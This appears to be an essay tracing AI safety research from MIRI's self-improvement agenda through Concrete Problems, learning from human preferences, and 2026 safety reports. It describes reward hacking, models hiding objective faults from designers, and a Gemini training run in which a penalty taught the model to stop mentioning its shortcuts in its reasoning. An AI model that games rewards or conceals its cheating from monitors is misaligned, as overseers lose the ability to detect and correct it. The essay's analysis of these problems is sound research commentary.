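Of the six research topics, only Vingean reflection depends directly on self-improvement. The other five would matter for a powerful AI that never changed its own code. But the hypothesis still affected MIRI's priorities. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a general AI that then created a superintelligence, rather than build the superintelligence themselves. If so, the outcome would depend on how well the first system reasoned about its successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a separate paper on Vingean reflection, gives the "intelligence explosion" as the reason for the work.

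It also admits that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on proofs. MIRI studied proofs because they were the best available model of how an agent could reason in general terms about its successor. This was a reasonable start if the lessons carried over to less tidy systems. Soares and Fallenstein gave some evidence that they might by noting that many of the same paradoxes had reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

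Soares and Fallenstein based their case for theory partly on a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play by searching a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. Developers have since built highly capable language models without one, which shows that it wasn't necessary for capability but doesn't refute the agenda, because the agenda asked for theory in order to justify confidence that a system is safe.

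### What logical induction solved

MIRI's biggest theoretical success was "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. The paper deals with logical uncertainty. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is fixed, but no computer can work out what it is, so a reasonable person would give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

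Garrabrant's method treats probabilities as prices in a market for tickets that pay £1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. If tickets for a distant digit of pi being 7 keep selling at 30p, a trader can sell 1,000 of them for £300 and expect to pay out about £100. The method sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time the prices settle, become consistent with one another and reflect patterns long before anyone has a proof. A system that reasons this way also learns to rely on its own future probabilities without being blocked by Löb's theorem.

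In a public question session that October, Soares, by then MIRI's director, said he considered the result serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of the five big open problems he had named the year before (MIRI, 2016). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thought it important.

The guarantees in "Logical Induction" hold only in the long run, and they don't specify how long that is. The algorithm needs far too much computation to use in practice. It assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions, so the questions about decisions remained open. A system that learns to rely on its own future probabilities also hasn't shown that a newly designed successor will share its goals. Logical induction advanced the theory of reasoning but left the original problem of a self-rewriting agent mostly unsolved.

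### Could people use tools instead?

While MIRI worked on agents, Holden Karnofsky questioned whether anyone needed to build them. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose work on larger and riskier projects later became Open Philanthropy. In May 2012 he published a long critique explaining why GiveWell didn't plan to recommend MIRI to donors. He argued that an AI programmed to maximize supposedly safe goals would still be extremely dangerous, because even a careful theory could contain a mistake. He preferred a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. He also thought MIRI's argument depended on a long series of specific assumptions.

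Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to be useful would have to search for plans that led to some result, and that people couldn't check the most complicated plans. In the 2013 meeting he gave the example of an AI that designs software for a laboratory to cure malaria. The design includes the beginnings of another AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the people reading it find the explanation too long to follow. Amodei answered that if the tool could also predict what would happen with and without that component, the difference should show up. How safely people can use a tool therefore depends on how well they can understand it, which Amodei called the "linchpin" of the debate.

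Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept finding that they disagreed with MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI later published a list of the disagreements, which all the participants approved. Four of them bear on self-improvement:

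| Question | Steinhardt, Amodei or Karnofsky | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can statistical methods make AI safe? | Steinhardt: they can be very robust, and logical methods probably won't scale to human-level AI | Observing good behaviour isn't enough; the AI needs principled reasoning and goals that people can inspect |
| Can people build a system that only answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei: this is relatively plausible | This is very hard |
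| Will AI below the human level greatly affect how people develop later AI? | Steinhardt: no | Building very powerful AI involves the AI deliberately improving itself |
| Should the hardest safety problems wait for better tools? | Karnofsky: yes, many of them | There may not be time, and tools that are both very helpful and safe may not exist |

The two sides disagreed less about statistics than the list suggests. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to use probabilities to reason about the outside world, where almost nothing is certain, and something like proof at the core of self-modification. Steinhardt and Amodei thought the AI that covers the world with smiling faces was implausible. They argued that it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy just to make them smile, and that a system with such a crude goal would probably break down long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky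 replied that the AI would understand the difference, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal. This is a good reply, and Krakovna later made the same point. But Steinhardt was also right that developers get many chances to notice crude goals in weaker systems, as Garfinkel later argued.

Existing language models are evidence for Steinhardt and Amodei's position on question-answering. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a system without goals that could answer general questions might take fifty years longer to develop than a safe superintelligence. Language models now answer questions on almost any subject, and developers built the first good ones with little help from AI. It is less clear whether these models lack goals in the sense he meant. Companies also soon trained them to act as agents because customers wanted that, which suggests that developers may not keep a question-answering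 system limited to answering questions.

Steinhardt was wrong about AI's effect on later AI. Models that can't yet replace Anthropic's researchers already write most of the company's code. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, mentions "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Yudkowsky was right that AI would help build more powerful AI, but he expected an agent that optimized itself. Today's models mostly work on successors that people have decided to train.

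The group also disagreed about who should do the research. Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics could take a problem described in ordinary English and formalize it themselves. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get at least halfway to solving a problem before handing it over. Three years later, Steinhardt and Amodei tried their own approach with "Concrete Problems".

### Would a capable AI solve the problem itself?

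Christiano had helped produce MIRI's best early result on the obstacle, but by 2015 he doubted that it needed separate work. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an AI that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do. The likely value of building a successor is one more thing for this AI to estimate, so it should judge that about as well as a person would and be as cautious as the stakes require. He concluded that researchers will either solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or can safely leave it to that AI.

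Soares and Fallenstein conceded in a footnote that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors, but they thought it prudent to check its reasoning about successors separately because so much depended on it.

Christiano also rejected the idea of a billion risky rewrites. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system nearly fourteen times as efficient, and by then its ability to design AI has grown so much that the earlier work is obsolete. He therefore thought the important changes would number in the tens. If each change carries a one-in-a-thousand risk to the system's goals, they have a 99% chance of surviving ten changes, compared with 37% for a thousand. The risks of related changes also tend to be correlated, so they add up more slowly than independent ones, and earlier versions can monitor later ones.

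He thought the most worrying kind of error was rare, because most bugs make a program fail visibly. To cause a catastrophe, a bug would have to leave the system working almost exactly as intended while changing its goals and giving it a reason to hide the change.

This is a strong answer to the case for proofs, but it depends on the first AI already sharing people's values. If the first AI has the wrong goals, it may have no reason to report a successor's faults, and those faults may be deliberate. Solving the Löbian obstacle wouldn't help in that case either, because an AI that perfectly preserved its goals would preserve the wrong ones. Error tolerance and value learning are the more useful parts of MIRI's agenda for an AI with faulty goals.

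Christiano's idea of leaving the problem to AI has also become more realistic, now that Claude agents, directed by humans, have worked on the related problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which covered the first four topics in the 2014 agenda. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to set out the case for it in detail. The version he found most convincing was that developers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a small mistake in a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

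This case now depends only on a system being so powerful that people can't intervene once it is running, and no longer on a machine rewriting itself. The research had started largely from the idea of self-improvement, but by 2017 its supporters could defend it as basic science.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory. He doubted that better ones would help, for three main reasons:

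- He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical theory of an ideal agent had helped anyone to fix or design a real AI system. Early advanced AI would probably resemble existing machine learning, which is hard to describe in such terms.
- Few AI researchers supported the work, including some who took the risks seriously and had studied it closely. In an earlier review, seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's advisers had mostly thought it had little potential to reduce the risk.
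- Another approach looked better. Developers could train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, and to check with people when it was unsure.

Dewey gave the research a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if it reached maturity and researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered his estimate to 10% when he allowed for that other work. He still wanted some of the research to continue, because few other people would do it and MIRI's researchers might be right. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this.

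Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect to prove an AI completely safe or free of bugs. He thought that if a careful project failed, it would most likely be because it couldn't build a working general AI, or because it noticed that its system was misaligned and couldn't fix it. He worried about design choices that look minor at first but are very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, an early decision that was still causing security flaws decades later. He thought theory helps developers avoid such choices, even if no single theorem prevents a particular accident.

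Dewey's first reason has held up best. The leading AI systems are enormous neural networks, and their developers don't design them by approximating an ideal agent. Training on human demonstrations and feedback, which Dewey favoured, became a standard method. It has produced useful assistants, but it may not work for systems that people can no longer evaluate, so Soares's worry about early design choices still stands. However, MIRI's theory hasn't given developers a better method.

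### From theory to a campaign

MIRI gradually put less emphasis on self-improvement when describing its research. In 2016 one of its researchers said they didn't generally think in terms of "proving the friendliness" of an AI, because the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have. The same year MIRI added a second agenda based on machine learning. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reorganized much of the older work around the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent has to fit its model of the world inside that world and reason about itself as part of it. This causes problems in several situations, including self-modification.

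Meanwhile, MIRI had put much of its effort into another line of research, which it began in 2017 and mostly kept private. At the end of 2020, it said this work had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It had concluded that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that only an international halt to the most advanced AI development was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

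MIRI's method changed more than its beliefs. In 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that MIRI should start on the theory at once because AI might develop too fast for people to wait for better tools. MIRI later still expected to have too little time, but it no longer thought it could finish the theory before AI became too powerful to control. Demski has since left the institute and kept working on the problem of successors. In *Seeking collaborators*, he asks others to join him and notes that nobody is funding the work.

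## Why did others start from existing machine learning?

MIRI began with an idealized reasoner and hoped to work towards real machines, while other researchers started from the learning systems that companies were already building. They looked for ways these systems go wrong and expected some of the fixes to work on more capable AI too. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei had argued for a similar approach in their 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky, and between 2015 and 2017 they and their colleagues turned it into a research programme.

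### As much care as a bridge

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) wrote that AI deserves the engineering care that people give to other technologies, such as bridges, and probably needs further precautions that bridges don't. The first claim applies to the software of 2015 and doesn't depend on how intelligent machines will become.

He thought that machine learning researchers wrote good software for training models but had no mature methods for engineering the models themselves. These had four defects:

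- **They are opaque.** A model may contain hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, and people can't easily see how these produce a prediction.
- **They are monolithic.** Engineers can't repair one part separately, because a change anywhere can alter the behaviour of the whole.
- **They are fragile.** A model can fail badly on data that differ from its training data.
- **They are poorly understood.** Nobody can say in advance which new situations a model will handle well.

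His example of fragility was a program that picks out names in text. The researchers Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu found that the same program was 92% accurate on one collection of texts but 58% accurate on another that looked similar. A developer who had tested it only on the first collection would have had no warning of the drop.

For the second question, Steinhardt considered only dangers that could seriously affect a large part of the world's population. He named five:

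- **Cyberattacks.** A small group with AI's help could turn internet-connected cars and other devices into weapons. The group would need no rare materials and could get computing power by hijacking other people's machines. The largest network of hijacked computers at the time had 30 million.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Small drones could be cheap and hard to detect, and larger weapons could malfunction.
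- **"Mis-optimization".** A powerful AI could pursue too narrow a goal and harm people in the process.
- **Unemployment.** AI could take over jobs faster than governments can respond, which could make societies less stable.
- **Opaque systems.** People could hand over markets, and eventually parts of government, to software that they can't understand or overrule. Steinhardt's warning sign was the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

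He thought each danger was unlikely but pointed out that the total risk could still be large. For example, if five independent dangers each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

None of the five requires a machine that improves itself, but Steinhardt kept two ideas from the older debate. He thought that an AI that learned from experience and ran faster than a brain might change too quickly for trial and error. He also thought AI would acquire knowledge more easily than values, for much the same reason Yudkowsky had given in 2013. Steinhardt and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what made the problem hard, and their main disagreement was about where to start.

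Steinhardt proposed five directions for research. Developers should find ways for AI to learn values instead of writing them in by hand. They should find ways to infer those values from unreliable evidence, since people often act against their own ideals. They should state precisely what a system must do and prove that it does it, make its reasoning easier to follow, and study specific risks with economists and security experts. He admitted that the third direction, precise specification and proof, was very hard even for simple products. A program might transcribe speech almost perfectly, yet nobody knows how to write "transcribes speech correctly" as a mathematical statement. A proof of safety would also need a precise statement of what it is meant to prove.

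### Who paid for it?

Steinhardt cited the new funding for AI safety as one reason for researchers to discuss the subject. The open letter of January 2015, which eventually collected more than 8,000 signatures, came with a list of topics by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The list ranges from AI's effects on the economy to keeping control of very capable systems, and an intelligence explosion is one of many possible subjects. Dietterich and Horvitz signed the letter, as did the founders of DeepMind and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The list's breadth attracted these people, but it also makes their signatures hard to interpret, because someone worried only about self-driving cars could honestly sign.

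Elon Musk's $10 million was more than four times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to figures in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute received over 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. Most recipients worked at universities, including Dietterich, who wanted to make AI systems detect unfamiliar situations and explain their behavior, and Russell, who worked on how machines could learn human values. MIRI also received a grant.

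Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell, which published its reasoning that August. Its main worry was that early work might be wasted. If the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away, later researchers would understand them better and might have to start again. GiveWell had three answers. First, many of the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within ten years. Second, a research field takes years to build. Third, much of the long-term research overlapped with present problems, so it could be useful even if it had no effect on the distant future. This third answer favours research on existing kinds of AI, since a solution to the Löbian obstacle would have had no use in the products of 2015.

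GiveWell also wasn't sure whether the open letter's signatories really supported research on loss of control, but it saw reason for concern either way. If they did, it reasoned, their support was evidence that the danger was serious. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it. This conclusion deserves less weight, because neglect by experts makes a problem more worth studying only if it is real, and doesn't make it more likely to be real.

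GiveWell was undecided on the speed of takeoff. It noted that chess programs had taken decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky made the case without settling the question. He defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years. Either an intelligence explosion or steady progress could lead to it. That August, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to Russell's new research centre at Berkeley, eleven times as much as it gave MIRI that year.

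The funder's main technical advisers in 2015 were Amodei and Steinhardt. They recommended research on learning values, on systems that know how reliable their own predictions are, on robustness to new conditions, and on making systems' decisions easier for people to understand. These topics are close to the list in Steinhardt's essay, which GiveWell quotes at length. The funder's agreement with these researchers was therefore not independent support for their approach.

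### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the approach its best-known form. Its six authors, who included Steinhardt and Christiano, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from a poorly designed machine learning system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

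| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | The objective covers the cleaning and nothing else |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The robot can score well without doing the job |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers | People can't check every decision, so the robot learns from too few corrections |
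| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see whether it helps | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor by methods that were safe in an office | The training didn't resemble the place of use |

General remedies are difficult, even though the examples sound easy to fix. A designer can penalize the robot for breaking vases but can't list everything else it might damage. A penalty for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

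They also considered limiting an agent's influence, measured by how precisely the agent can control its surroundings. On this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, the same as a desk lamp switch, because the agent can only press it or not.

Reward hacking is just as hard to fix. Suppose a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. One proposed safeguard was a "trip wire", a weakness that designers deliberately leave in the system so they can stop any agent that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

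*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately left superintelligence out of its argument, on the grounds that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents and that doing so could lead to needless speculation. Olah wrote in Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that concerns should be grounded in real machine learning research. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalls watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The paper's approach also suited such researchers, who could run an experiment on a robot knocking over vases without first accepting any claim about an intelligence explosion.

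The six authors still had powerful systems in mind. They expected the five problems to matter more as AI took on more complicated tasks with less supervision. But an experiment with a simple robot can't show whether a remedy will work on a system that can understand it, and the paper's discussion of trip wires suggests that some remedies won't.

Much of the list has lasted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a new roadmap by Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and John Schulman, the last two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, still includes robustness and alignment. It also makes monitoring, the detection of hazards in a system, a main topic.

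### Wouldn't companies do this anyway?

In July 2017 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, explained his reasons to the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman, who published a summary as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into predicting what will happen, choosing actions, and having complicated goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, because the goal was often simple, such as winning at Go. If those two abilities got too far ahead of work on goals, developers might build general AI with little experience of specifying complicated goals. He wanted work on goals to catch up before then.

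He also thought safety research should be worth doing even for someone who didn't care about the long term. If a method has to solve a real problem now, its inventors soon find out whether it works. MIRI's researchers had no such check, since they could prove a theorem about a self-modifying agent without learning whether any real system would resemble that agent.

Kaufman then asked why anyone should support this work for altruistic reasons, since companies already want their systems to behave as intended. Amodei answered that transparency and safety are hard and that most of their benefits come later, so companies will do too little. Suppose a project costs a company $1 million, saves it $800,000 over the next few years, and later brings other people $5 million in benefits. The project is well worth doing, but a company that counts only its own savings will turn it down.

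That argument works best for research whose benefits are distant or shared. It gives donors little reason to pay for fixing faults that annoy customers today, because companies will fix those themselves. Amodei's first example turned out to be partly such a problem.

He added that the work would be more urgent if general AI needed only larger versions of existing methods, because research on goals would then have less time to catch up. Progress since 2017 has looked much more like this case than like the one in which general AI needs many new breakthroughs.

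### Learning from human preferences

Amodei's example was a paper from a month earlier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train an agent on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The training repeats three steps:

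1. The agent acts in a simulated world and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or say that they can't be compared.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the two scores are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

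e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so that one careless click doesn't count as strong evidence.

Because the reward model stands in for the person, the agent can practise for thousands of hours while people judge less than 1% of what it does. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This saved effort on some tasks but made the results worse on others.

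The team first used tasks with a known score, which it hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons the agent improved at most of them, but it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. The game gives points only for overtaking, which an agent seldom does by accident, but people also rewarded the agent for getting close to other cars.

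The team then tried tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. In *Enduro*, an agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. For the Atari games, computing cost about $25, and five hours of human judgement would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rally went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent pursued that part. Collecting new comparisons during training usually corrected such mistakes, but only where people could see them. Garfinkel's example of the robotic gripper that only appeared to hold its object came from the same line of work.

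In 2020 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a language model, using human comparisons to train it to summarize text. OpenAI then used comparisons to train models to follow instructions, and that work led to ChatGPT in 2022. The method has since become routine. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for instance, lists human preference data among the material used after pretraining.

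For people who wanted to influence real AI systems, this is the approach's greatest success. It also shows a drawback of choosing research that is useful now. Learning from preferences helped turn language models into products that people would pay for, and the revenue funded larger models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably count this against the method, even though it made each model behave better.

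### What happens when the system gets stronger?

MIRI published its own machine learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in the same summer as "Concrete Problems". In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues welcomed the other paper and shared several of its topics, but they set a stricter standard. They wrote that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think of some strategy.

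Researchers who started from existing machine learning used the example of a program that learns a video game by trying to raise its score. A weak learner has to play the game properly because it can't find anything better. A stronger one may find a glitch that gives it endless points and stop playing the way its designers wanted, so greater ability can make the behaviour worse. A system that understands its situation even better may have a reason to hide a fault in its objective, since its designers would correct the fault if they knew.

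Several of their eight topics follow from this. One is how to make a system detect when its training data don't settle a question. Dietterich had told MIRI about a classifier in his laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides very accurately. His team had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier had learned to tell the insects apart by the size of the air bubbles in the slides. Ideally, it would have requested more examples before relying on the bubbles. Other topics include objectives that a system can satisfy without going to extremes, and ways to remove its incentive to deceive its operators.

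Taylor and colleagues also wanted far stronger guarantees than usual, such as a guarantee that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain point. An accuracy of 95% would not be enough for them, because a system that made 1,000 critical decisions would get about 50 wrong.

Their principle is right about a final solution, but developers also need methods for the systems they have now. A method that will fail on a much stronger model can still be worth using if researchers notice the failure in time and have something better ready. Amodei and Steinhardt did not need an intelligence explosion to justify their research, but their approach works best without a sudden one, because it relies on gradual progress to give researchers chances to find and fix failures.

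Developers look for signs of cheating in the reasoning that today's models write out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the answers. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning,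 the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

This small run wasn't part of any product, but it closely matches what Taylor and colleagues feared. Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to catch cheating only while the model writes its cheating down, and here ordinary training unintentionally removed that evidence. The result also supports Amodei, because Google learned this from an experiment and uses it to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But Google could detect the shortcuts the model didn't mention only because the answers showed signs of them. On tasks too difficult for people or other programs to check, the answers might not show any.

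Tests can also lag behind models. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its reasoning revealed, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

A second piece of evidence concerns why present systems have not caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful work in secret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

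Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, their explanation raises a concern about the machine learning approach. After ten years of work, including the widespread use of human feedback, the best reason to think these models safe was still their limited capability, a reason MIRI had called unsatisfactory in 2016. It is a sensible reason for using today's models, since a system that can't do great harm doesn't have to be perfectly aligned. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limit of its analysis that dangerous abilities might change suddenly with scale.

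Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a December report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This encouraging result would fit with the developers' repairs working, but how much it shows about safety depends on whether the testers could catch cheating that the models didn't mention. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better aligned or has only taught them to do well on alignment tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

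Cotra also reports that both companies said they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Steinhardt and Amodei expected progress in safety to happen this way, with developers finding a fault and pausing to repair it. This takes time, and companies have less of it when AI research speeds up or a rival keeps going.

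## Did superintelligence distract from present harms?

Amodei and Steinhardt studied existing AI partly to prepare for more powerful systems. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wanted people to study it because it was already affecting defendants, patients and job seekers. In a 2016 opinion piece in *The New York Times*, she called the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) quotes the passage as typical of the near-term faction.

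Crawford's complaint combines the claim that present harms deserve priority on their merits with the claim that talk of superintelligence takes attention or money away from them. The first is a judgement about values and very uncertain facts, while the second describes an effect that researchers can try to measure. Either claim could be true without the other. Present harms might deserve most of the money even if talk of superintelligence had never diverted any from them, and some distraction might be justified if the distant danger were serious enough.

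### The harms Crawford and Calo named

That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, set out the evidence in *Nature*. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using AI although nobody had agreed on how to measure its lasting effects on people. They gave examples from several fields:

- **Advertising.** In a 2013 study, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks than searches for names associated with white people.
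- **Courts.** The news organisation ProPublica found that software used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.
- **Policing.** Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made some people more likely to become police targets but didn't reduce crime.
- **Medicine.** A program that predicted complications from pneumonia advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

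The medical error arose from a good practice at the hospital, which automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care. These patients therefore rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care, and the program learned to treat asthma as a good sign. Dietterich's insect classifier had made the same kind of mistake by relying on air bubbles, so technical safety research could help with this harm.

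In the court example, the company that sold the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. ProPublica and the company could both be right. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A tool flags 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, and 70% of those it flags in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 150 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend (30%), but 90 of the 700 in the second (13%). Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but people still have to decide which difference between the groups is unfair.

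Crawford and Calo thought the usual responses were useful but not enough. Companies fixed problems after complaints, as Google did when its software labelled a black couple as gorillas. Designers asked future users about their values, but usually assumed the system would be built. Thought experiments about superintelligence, or about whom a self-driving car should kill, left out questions such as whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

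Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone involved, from the first idea to regulation. In Chicago, for example, researchers would look at how the police had collected their data, ask residents about it, and check whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work.

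Crawford and Calo's examples make a strong case for that funding, but they don't show that concern about superintelligence was the reason it was missing. The two also gave no figures on where attention or money had gone.

### How much should an uncertain catastrophe count?

The philosopher Huw Price makes the opposing case in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), drawing on ordinary safety engineering. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

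Price suggests that people should accept no more risk from a technology that might kill everyone than they do from commercial aviation, where he estimates about one serious accident per ten million flights. He concludes that setting the danger aside requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let anyone with a frightening enough story control the budget. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed mugger who tries to get your wallet by promising an enormous reward or threatening an enormous harm. If the stakes are large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify paying. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable and answers that people must rely on experts to judge which dangers are plausible. He also says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster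 are far from tiny. The median answer in the 2016 survey was 5%, and even Garfinkel's sceptical estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

That is a good answer about the size of the danger, but a donor also needs to know how much a grant would reduce it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kall all eight billion people, or 80 million deaths on average. A research programme that reduces this risk by one part in 100,000 saves 800 lives on average, while one that reduces it by one part in 100 million saves fewer than one. In 2016 nobody could tell which of these a typical grant would achieve, and Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars makes most sense as a doubt about whether such work would help. By contrast, people who correct a biased risk score can at least check whether its errors have fallen.

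Price's rule therefore supports some early work on superintelligence, especially when few people are doing it and the first grants can show whether progress is possible. The rule doesn't by itself justify giving superintelligence more resources than present harms.

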